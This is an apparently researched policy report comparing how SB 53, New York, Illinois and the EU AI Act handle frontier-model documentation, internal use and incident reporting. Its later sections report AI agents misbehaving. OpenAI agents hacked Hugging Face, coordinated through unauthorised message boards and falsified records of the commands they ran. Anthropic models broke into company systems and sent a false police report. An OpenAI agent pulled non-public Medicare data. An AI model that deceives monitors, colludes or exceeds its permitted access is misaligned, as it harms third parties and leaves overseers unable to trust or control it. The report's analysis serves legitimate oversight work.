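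Companies that build products on a model are entitled to separate documents, which must give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. The developer can leave out trade secrets. Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence are exempt from both kinds of documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

### The Model Report

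Article 55 adds duties that apply only to developers of systemic-risk models. Each developer must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, as Prighter's *Chapter 5* sets out. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and report serious incidents.

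Systemic risk under the Act is broader than catastrophic risk under SB 53. The Act's preamble mentions weapons, hacking and loss of control, as well as models that copy themselves or train other models. A developer whose model can do AI research would therefore struggle to argue that this ability falls outside its EU risk assessment, whereas in California this is open to dispute.

Article 55 obliges developers to do these things without prescribing a report on them. The Code of Practice fills the gap. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, the counterpart of California's safety framework, and gives it to the AI Office. The Code expects the framework to be ready within four weeks of the notification. The signatory then prepares a Model Report for each systemic-risk model. On capabilities, the report must include:

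- a description of the model's architecture, capabilities and tendencies, how the developer trained it, and how it differs from the developer's other models on the market;
- an account of how the developer has used the model and expects others to use it, including any use in developing or evaluating other models;
- the results of the risk assessment, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
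- reports from outside evaluators, or the reason why there are none.

The developer must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, how much margin for error it has left, and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold.

The samples make the report to the AI Office more informative than a Californian transparency report. In California, a company can simply tell the public that its model "did not reach our threshold" on hacking. The AI Office receives the test results and a few of the model's attempted break-ins, so a specialist can judge whether the test was too easy or the scoring too lenient. The Code lets signatories redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. But the developer designs most of the tests, so a dangerous ability that it never looked for will not appear in the report.

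The Model Report is due by the time the developer releases the model in the EU. A signatory acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it submits an interim version explaining why it is going ahead with the release, so customers may be using the model before the AI Office has read the full results. Developers don't have to wait for approval before releasing a model. Signatories update the report when their reasoning no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

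### Who signed, and who refused

The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an overview of the Act's enforcement. The Commission says most relevant providers have signed. Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned in July 2025 that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow model development in Europe.

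Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in the same month that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes the Model Report. The company called other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation and objected to the rules on copyright. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

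Meta's objection has some merit for the Model Report, because the Act lets the AI Office ask for evaluation results but does not require developers to send them unprompted. But the Code is optional. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* says that a developer who does not sign must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in the Code, and warn that they may receive more requests for information because the AI Office will know less about their work. Refusing to sign therefore frees a company from the Code's deadlines and format, but probably not from having to reveal similar information. Signing makes compliance easier to show but does not prove it, and a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of that chapter.

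### What reaches the public

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. The Commission does not appear to have published the list by early December 2026, sixteen months after the rules took effect. In September it also would not say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

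A full list would be a significant disclosure because it could include models that developers had reported to the Commission but not yet announced. The exception for confidential information would probably let the Commission leave those out. The public would then learn of few models that had not already launched, though the list would confirm which models the Commission considers the most dangerous.

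The Model Report itself stays with the AI Office. Signatories agree to publish a summary of it, and of their framework, if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Documents can also become public under the rules on fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission overrule a company's claim that a document in the Commission's file is confidential if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The Commission must give the company at least a week's warning, and the company can object.

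### Powers and fines since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce these duties. It relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office talks with a developer's staff about the developer's practices. This approach had limits. In May 2026, after four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model, the Commission still could not say whether it would get access, The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

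On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information and access to a model for testing, and to require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It still prefers to try dialogue first, but after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could use even its recall power "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen. If there appears to be a breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage, the Commission can in urgent cases order interim measures before opening proceedings, and keep a model off the market while it investigates.

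Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years to act after the conduct ends. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts that period, up to ten years in total.

The maximum fine for an intentional or negligent breach is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a laboratory that escapes SB 53's penalties because it relies on investors' money can still be fined in Europe.

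Article 101, which governs fines on developers of general-purpose models, also applies the 3% ceiling to misleading answers to the regulator. Lawfare and Steptoe both give a lower ceiling, 1% or €7.5 million, but that figure comes from Article 99, which covers information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems. The lower ceiling could encourage secrecy, because a company might pay less for a false answer than for an honest one that exposed a larger breach.

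### The requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents developers in the EU. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.) The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies, which it did not name. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, later said that it had asked roughly ten companies with the most advanced models about safety, and roughly twenty companies about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms were among the recipients. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives a higher count for the copyright group, saying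 that it alone included more than 30 companies, none of which had published a training summary or taken part in the informal dialogues.

The safety questions covered the security of models, the use of outside evaluators, and the monitoring of models after release. Under Article 91 the Commission must state the purpose of a request, the information it wants and the deadline, and must warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law a company may decline to answer a "simple" request but may not answer falsely. Under Article 101, however, the Commission can fine a developer for failing to comply with an Article 91 request, so a developer that relied on the title to decline would take a risk.

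In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. "Investigating" may overstate the legal position. Virkkunen said in November that the first step is always a request for information and that opening an investigation was also possible, which suggests the Commission had not formally opened one.

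By then every company had replied, and the AI Office was analysing the answers. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* lists them: how many incidents there had been, which had taken place in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. She told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

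### Model B while it is still in training

The hypothetical Californian company plans to train model B with 3×10^26 operations. If the run lasts 90 days at a steady pace, B passes the EU threshold at the end of the third day and California's on the thirtieth. Under SB 53, the company does not have to tell anyone that the run has begun. Under the EU guidelines, it should notify the Commission before the first day, or at the latest two weeks after it knows the size of the run.

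The company may answer that a model in training falls under the Act's exception for research and development before release, described in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. It could also cite a Commission official's October statement, reported in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out and affected the EU market.

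The Commission has the better argument for a model that the developer means to release in the EU. According to the preamble, developers should give notice before training ends, which would make little sense if the duty began only at release. The Commission's summary of the rules also refers to developers who know that they "are developing" one of the most advanced models. The official was answering a different question, about agents that escape from tests. The Commission's argument is weaker for a model that will never leave the laboratory, since early notice is meant to let the AI Office prepare for a release.

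When the notice is due therefore depends largely on what the company intends when it plans the run. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model. If the company already plans to sell a fine-tuned copy of B in Europe, the copy and B are one model, and the notice is due at the start. If it decides to sell a copy only after several months, it can claim that it had nothing to notify until then. Internal planning documents would be the best evidence of its plans, and the Commission could request them.

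If the company does notify, the AI Office learns that B will exist, and roughly how large it will be, long before rivals or the public do. It does not learn that B later does most of the company's research. To find that out, it would have to request the technical file or ask specific questions, and a run thirty times the threshold would give it good reason to. Otherwise, if the company has signed the Code, the Office learns this only after B has been at work for six months, from the Model Report on the fine-tuned copy, which must describe how the company has used the model in developing others.

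If the company does not give notice, it risks a fine of up to 3% of its $2 billion revenue, or $60 million, which is sixty times the maximum for a single violation in California. Until the copy goes on sale, the Commission would have to learn of the omission from an employee, a journalist or its scientific panel. After that, the company would have to describe B's training in the Model Report or the technical file, including dates and computing power that show when the notice was due.

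## Models used only inside the company

Developers usually use new models for their own projects before customers can use them. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in 2023, and Anthropic's staff used trial versions of Claude Opus 4.6 more and more widely during the last stage of its training. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) collects these examples from the companies' system cards. Its May 2026 version also cites METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, which estimated that in February and March 2026 the best models inside the laboratories were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

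Internal use makes secrecy easier because nobody outside the company can try the model. It can also be more valuable to the company than selling access if the model is good enough at AI research to help design its successors.

### Which event sets off which duty

Each duty starts with a particular event in a model's life, and the same event can have different consequences in California and the EU.

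| Event | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts on a model that will pass the compute threshold | The company becomes a frontier developer; a large one must publish a safety framework | Notice to the Commission, at least if the company means to sell the model in the EU |
| The company's staff use the model | Confidential summaries of any risk assessment | Disputed |
| Outside testers get access | Nothing more | Probably nothing more |
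| The company sells work that the model does, but no access to it | Nothing more | The model may count as on the market |
| Customers get access | Transparency report | Technical file, training summary and, from signatories of the Code of Practice, a Model Report |

### What "deploy" leaves out

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report on a model only when it "deploys" the model by making it available to a third party. A company's own staff are not a third party, so the company can use a model internally indefinitely without publishing a report on it, however capable or dangerous the model is.

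Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model is not deployment either, but the main purpose can be hard to identify. Suppose a bank tries an unreleased model on its own software for a month and sends the developer a list of the model's faults. The developer has deployed the model if the main purpose was the bank's own use, but not if it was to get the list of faults. The price, the contract and the number of such customers would all be evidence, but the act does not specify whose purpose matters when the bank's and the developer's differ.

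The act also doesn't define "third party," so it is unclear whether a sister company that uses the model counts as one. The test for whether a developer is large counts its affiliates' revenue as well as its own, which suggests that the act treats a corporate group as a single unit for that purpose.

The definition covers access to a model but not access to what the model produces. A company could use an unreleased model to write software or design drugs and sell the results without having to publish a report under California law.

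### The confidential summaries

SB 53 has two other duties that apply to internal use. A large developer must cover internal use in its published framework. It must also send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing.

Because the duty covers "any" assessment, a developer must summarise the assessments it makes but has no separate duty to make one. The developer's framework partly fills this gap, because the developer must comply with it. If the developer commits in the framework to an assessment before a model starts doing research on its own, it must carry out that assessment and summarise it. But if it commits to one only when a model passes a high threshold, and judges that none has, there may be nothing to summarise.

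The schedule is also flexible. A developer could propose to report every six months and argue that its assessments take that long. A yearly schedule would be harder to defend as reasonable because the default is quarterly. Even the default is slow compared with the pace of the industry. A model that enters internal use on 1 April and goes on sale on 1 June will already be public when the summary for that quarter arrives at the end of June.

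A developer may not mislead Cal OES in a summary, because the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers statements to Cal OES as well as to the public. The clause that allows redactions covers only documents that a developer publishes, so a developer has no express right to redact parts of a confidential summary, though it can write a short one.

Few people will read the summaries, because Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The act lets Cal OES and the attorney general pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that clause omits the internal-use summaries. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports, but it only has to provide a way to submit the summaries and take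 precautions to protect them. The state's annual public reports will not cover the summaries either.

It is not publicly known whether Cal OES has received any of these summaries. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which links to the reporting portal, listed them in August 2026 among the documents that developers can submit, but gave no submission figures. No developer appears to have acknowledged sending one. A company on the default schedule would have owed three by the end of September 2026.

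Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies must report to Cal OES on their internal use of models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was known to be a large one. xAI had trained a model above the threshold but was therefore not known to have to report to Cal OES on its internal use. Other companies may well have qualified as large frontier developers without announcing it.

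### "Placing on the market" in the EU

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model "on the market". This means first supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act also covers AI systems, which combine a model with the software, interfaces and tools that let it act, when they are "put into service". That includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. Article 2 does not apply this second trigger to models, so on a first reading a model that only its developer uses falls outside the Act.

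Recital 97, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. But under the recital, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

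The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe when that exception does not apply. The last of their nine examples of placing a model on the market is a model that a company uses for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

The EU rule is broader than California's. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen its public chatbot for abuse, or to choose among job applicants in Paris, could have all the duties of a provider under EU law. Neither use would count as deployment under SB 53.

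### Is internal use alone enough?

The difficult case is a model that only does research for its developer. Pistillo calls this case an open question and gives arguments on both sides.

The main argument for covering such a model is that it cannot do much research until the company gives it access to code, computers and experimental results, which makes it part of a system. When employees in the EU start using that system, the company has put it into service there, and under recital 97 the model inside it then counts as placed on the market. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, makes the same argument. Pistillo adds that excluding the model would be odd, because the Act would then apply to an in-house system built on a narrow, weaker model but not to one built on the company's most powerful model.

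Pistillo also considers a shorter argument, that "commercial activity" includes any use in the provider's own business. Every internal use of a model would then place it on the market. But a court would probably hesitate to adopt this reading, because it would remove most of the difference between the Act's two triggers.

One argument against coverage is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Another is that Article 2 mentions only placing on the market when it refers to models. The strongest is the exception in recital 97 for purely internal processes, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The words "in any case" suggest that the exception applies even when the company has built the model into a system, and the argument for coverage depends on that step. A supporter of coverage could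 reply that a recital only helps to interpret the articles and can't override them, but the sentence about systems that supports coverage comes from the same recital and has no more authority than the exception.

The outcome therefore depends on whether research is "essential for providing a product or a service to third parties". A developer would argue that it is not, because its existing products would keep working if the research stopped. The Commission could reply that an AI company's products come out of its research, so a model that designs the next product is essential to providing it. The developer's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but its case is much weaker if the same model also maintains the code of a product on sale or monitors that product for security problems. Such use is likely once a company has a model that can do most of its technical work.

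The Commission has not resolved this. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission had promised to clarify providers' duties during development, before a model reaches the market, but that its guidelines explain little about them.

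### The research exemptions

Article 2(8), one of two further provisions that exempt research, covers research, testing and development activity on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption may no longer apply once the company uses the model to do research, because the company may already have put a system into service by then.

Article 2(6) exempts a model or system that a company builds for scientific research and uses for nothing else. The Act does not define scientific research, but its preamble contrasts it with product-oriented research, which the Act exempts only until the result goes into service. To find the boundary, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation. Under that regulation, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a chemical a year, while product-oriented research aims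 to develop a product or improve its production and may run at full scale.

On that analogy, a model that a company trains to have a hidden flaw, so that researchers can study how to detect it, would be exempt, but a model that finds ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would not. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is a scientific project despite its enormous size, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific research. A discovery about how neural networks learn may also start as pure science and then become the basis of the next product.

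Whether the EU AI Act covers an internal model also depends on where it is used. A model that a Californian company runs in California for Californian staff may never enter service in the EU. If employees in Dublin use it, there is an argument that the Act covers it. If they only receive its results, the company could still fall under a provision of Article 2 that covers foreign providers of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. But that provision concerns systems, and falling under it does not by itself mean that the model has been placed on the market. A developer could avoid the question by keeping the model away from its European offices.

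### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois based their laws on California's, and neither will require a public transparency report on a model that stays inside the company. Their laws differ in who can check what the company does with such a model. New York's specialised office may ask more questions than a general emergency agency would, but the New York act may not cover a model confined to California.

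From 2028, the Illinois audit may require a developer to reveal an unreleased model to an outsider. To check whether a company follows its framework, including any section on internal use, an auditor has to know which models the company is using. A public version of the findings need not name the model, since the auditor's job is to verify compliance.

### Two models that became known without general release

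In 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, although it did not offer the model to the general public. It gave selected organisations access, mainly so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. METR tested an early version in March and reported in May that the model could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR said its tests were unreliable for longer tasks.

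The law explains only part of this disclosure. Anthropic could let METR test the model without having to report under California law, because the purpose of the access was evaluation. The organisations that used the model on their own software were third parties in the ordinary sense and were not mainly evaluating it, so giving them access was probably a deployment. If it was, and if Anthropic was a large frontier developer, the company had to publish a transparency report that included a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. But Anthropic chose to let outsiders use the model, and it volunteered much of the detail in the card, including its account of how it used the model internally. If it had kept the model for its own staff, SB 53 would have required only confidential summaries.

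OpenAI's disclosures about its mathematics model were more clearly voluntary. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model that it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. The month before, OpenAI had claimed that the same model produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the papers came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

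No disclosure law seems to have required OpenAI to reveal any of this. OpenAI had not deployed the model, since nobody outside the company had received it, and skill at mathematics is not one of the dangers in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI chose to reveal that the model existed and that a machine could produce such results. It revealed less about how capable the model was, because judging that from 722 papers also requires knowing how many problems the model attempted, how much computing power each took and how much people helped. The papers did not disclose how OpenAI had trained the model.

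California's rules could leave the public knowing about such a model's achievements, which OpenAI wanted to advertise, but not about the dangers OpenAI had assessed. If OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, any assessment of the catastrophic risks of using it in house belongs in the summaries to Cal OES, which the public can't read.

A mathematician in Bonn who builds on one of the manuscripts is using an AI system's output in the EU. That may bring the system within the AI Act's general scope, but it does not clearly trigger the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Commission would have to read the Act more broadly to demand a Model Report on that basis alone.

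### Proposals to cover internal use

Representative Trahan's proposed federal rules on recursive self-improvement would cover models before release, because the duty would depend on what a company does with a model, regardless of whether it sells the model. OpenAI's suggested change to SB 53 is narrower. It would require developers to monitor models in training or testing but not to disclose what those models can do.

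A rule on internal use needs a clear trigger, which is harder to define than a sale or release. A release happens on a particular day, whereas Anthropic's staff started using Opus 4.6 gradually, in several versions, before its training was complete. SB 53 refers to using a model "extensively internally" but does not define the phrase. A legislature could define it by the number of employees with access or by the share of research computing that the model directs.

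A disclosure law could use the capability thresholds that companies have set for themselves, but these differ. Among the company frameworks Pistillo compares, Anthropic's tests whether a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Google's has one threshold for substantially speeding up research and a higher one for replacing, at a similar cost, any team that works on improving AI. A model could therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's. A common legal test would remove this inconsistency, but a developer could still avoid the test by dividing the work among several models, unless the law counted them together.

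Developers have a reasonable objection to public reports on such models, because announcing that a model can do most of a laboratory's research would show rivals that the approach works. A confidential notice to a regulator within, say, 30 days of extensive use would largely avoid this problem. The Code of Practice already has a similar but later requirement. A signatory's Model Report must broadly describe the techniques the signatory plans to use to develop the model over the following six months, including the use of other AI models, but the report is due only when the model reaches the EU market.

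### Model B from January to October

The hypothetical company starts training model B on 1 January 2027. That day it becomes a large frontier developer and must have a safety framework on its website. If this is its first framework, publishing it would suggest to attentive rivals that a run above 10^26 operations has begun. The company could avoid this by voluntarily publishing a framework a year earlier. It does not have to notify California of the run, but it may have to notify the Commission.

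Training ends on 31 March, and B starts doing the company's research the next day. Before B starts this work, the company must follow whatever procedure its framework sets for extensive internal use, and it can skip an assessment only if the framework allows it. In May the company gives B to an outside laboratory for testing, which does not count as a deployment.

The first summary that could cover B's work is due on 30 June, six months after training began and three months after B started work. In an honest summary, the company might report that it had assessed an unreleased model, found that the model could carry out long projects without help, and judged the risk of its evading control to be low. A few people at Cal OES would then know that B exists and roughly what it can do. A company that wanted to reveal less might write only that it had assessed the internal use of its frontier models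 and found no unacceptable risk. It is uncertain whether such a brief statement counts as a summary, but someone at Cal OES would have to notice the omission and ask about it.

In July the company lets model B maintain the software behind model A, which it sells in the EU. Until then it could argue that B's research was a purely internal process. Now a product on the EU market depends on B's work, so the Commission has a strong argument that B is on the market too. If so, the company would owe a technical file and a risk assessment for B long before any customer can use it. The company could reduce this risk by keeping B on research and giving the maintenance to A, though the maintenance would be somewhat worse.

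The company sends Cal OES a second summary on 30 September. On 1 October it releases the weaker copy and publishes its transparency report, which does not have to mention B. If the company had told Cal OES at the outset that it would report every six months, at the end of March and September, the only summary covering B's work would have arrived the day before the release.

If the company cancels the release and keeps B for its own research, California will still receive summaries at the same intervals, but the company will never have to publish a report on B.

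## Reports after an incident

California requires developers to report certain incidents whether the model is on sale or used only internally, so a government can learn about a model that was never released. The duty applies only if the incident did enough harm or the model deceived its developer. Most incidents involving frontier models in 2026 probably did not meet either condition.

### California's four kinds of incident

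SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES. According to the act's text in AGORA, the term covers four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury;
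- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

All but the last of these incident types require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report it to Cal OES unless someone was hurt, even though the thief would have nearly everything needed to run the model. The harm thresholds also produce odd results. A developer must report an escaped model that injures one person but not one that steals $900 million, unless the model also deceives the developer, because property losses count only above $1 billion.

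The deception clause is the most likely of the four to reveal something new about what a model can do, but it requires the developer to make two judgements. The first is whether the behaviour occurred in a test designed to elicit it. A company doesn't have to report that its model switched off monitoring in a test built to see whether it would, but it may have to report the same behaviour during ordinary work. The second is whether the episode shows a "materially increased" risk of a disaster of the scale SB 53 covers, and the act does not explain how to measure the increase.

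The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statutory test for the shorter deadline concerns danger still to come, so a company that discovers a fatal accident after all danger has passed has 15 days. The National Law Review alert instead summarises the shorter deadline as applying when an incident "involves death or serious bodily injury".

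On its reporting form, Cal OES asks for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use. A developer can provide all of this without giving a test score. Members of the public can also file reports, but Cal OES is required to review only those from developers.

### Shorter deadlines in New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and its definition of an incident largely follows California's. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute report notes. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports, which start when a signatory becomes aware that its model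 was involved in the incident.

| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
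| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights | 5 days |
| Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories to the Code must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. They must also explain the chain of events and analyse the root cause, which gives the AI Office much more information than the short description California requires. They must report a theft of weights within five days, even if it harms nobody.

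The EU rule's weakness is its definition of "serious". The Act lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposes a company's confidential files does not clearly fit any of these. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches would cover it, but the Code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act.

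Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that the EU AI Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the reporting duty applies. This uncertainty has already affected which reports the AI Office receives. According to the article, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident named after RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company.

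OpenAI did file a report on another incident, involving a German wiki for software developers. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) describes how four outside researchers found that 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used the wiki as a noticeboard, making 14,666 edits between 11 May and 2 July. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received OpenAI's report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident before the researchers found it.

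### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report, and announced this in late July. European Commission officials said OpenAI had already told the Commission privately, as had Anthropic about its own incidents (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

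It is unclear whether SB 53 required a report. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion, so the answer depends on the law's deception clause. The evidence on that clause comes from two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, another nonprofit, who spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports their finding that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had succeeded in places in making it look as if they had run different commands. METR called the falsification small in scale.

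OpenAI had set up the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception arguably does not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the deception did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, since the agents seem mainly to have been trying to work out how the test was scored. A critic could answer that SB 53 includes a model evading its developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and that hundreds of agents acting together against their instructions make a catastrophe of that kind look more likely. The critic seems to have the better argument about the agents' behaviour, but would still have to connect that behaviour to a disaster of the size the act requires.

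The usual reading is that SB 53 did not apply. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, calls the omission a mistake. OpenAI's proposed amendment on breaches of other companies' security also suggests this, because it would be unnecessary if SB 53 already clearly covered such conduct. If OpenAI did file a report with Cal OES, the public would not know, because such reports are exempt from public-records requests.

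The EU position is also disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The disclosures revealed a good deal about capability. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI said the activity came mainly from an internal research model it did not intend to release. The public thus learned that such a model existed. The outside researchers found that more than 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. By sharing results, the agents achieved things they probably could not have done alone. Any rival can now conclude that agents of this kind can organise themselves.

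The researchers could say much less about the model itself. They could not query it, although it was involved in 95% of the attack activity, according to a letter from Senator Josh Hawley. Hawley also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about the model. The researchers' assessment mainly covered 7 to 13 July, but the agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The researchers did not determine when OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour, which matters because the deadlines in California and under the Code run from the developer's discovery.

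### Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July

Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches dated back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

Anthropic probably had no duty to tell California, because the known facts include no injury, no theft of Anthropic's weights and no deception of Anthropic. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach may have applied, depending on whether the Act covers models under test and on when Anthropic learned of the breaches, rather than when they happened. Anthropic informed the Commission before the public, but the officials called this a bilateral contact and said they might need to follow up more formally.

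The disclosure showed that models could break into real companies' systems, but a break-in is weak evidence of how capable a model is. A model that succeeds in three of four attempts is far more dangerous than one that succeeds in three of ten thousand, yet the list of victims would look the same for both. An incident can also reflect a company's precautions more than its model's capabilities.

Two of Anthropic's later disclosures concerned less harmful conduct that the reporting laws cover even less well. In October it disclosed that a model had sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police in July (UA.News' *US FTC seeks testimony from Anthropic executives*). It also told the State Department that a test model had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form in August and one in May, none of which the department processed (UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*).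 A false murder report could put someone in danger if armed officers responded, but SB 53 does not require a company to report such an incident unless someone is hurt.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The Australian case has the clearest timeline because the government later released its correspondence. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending on 19 June. It gained access to a government portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

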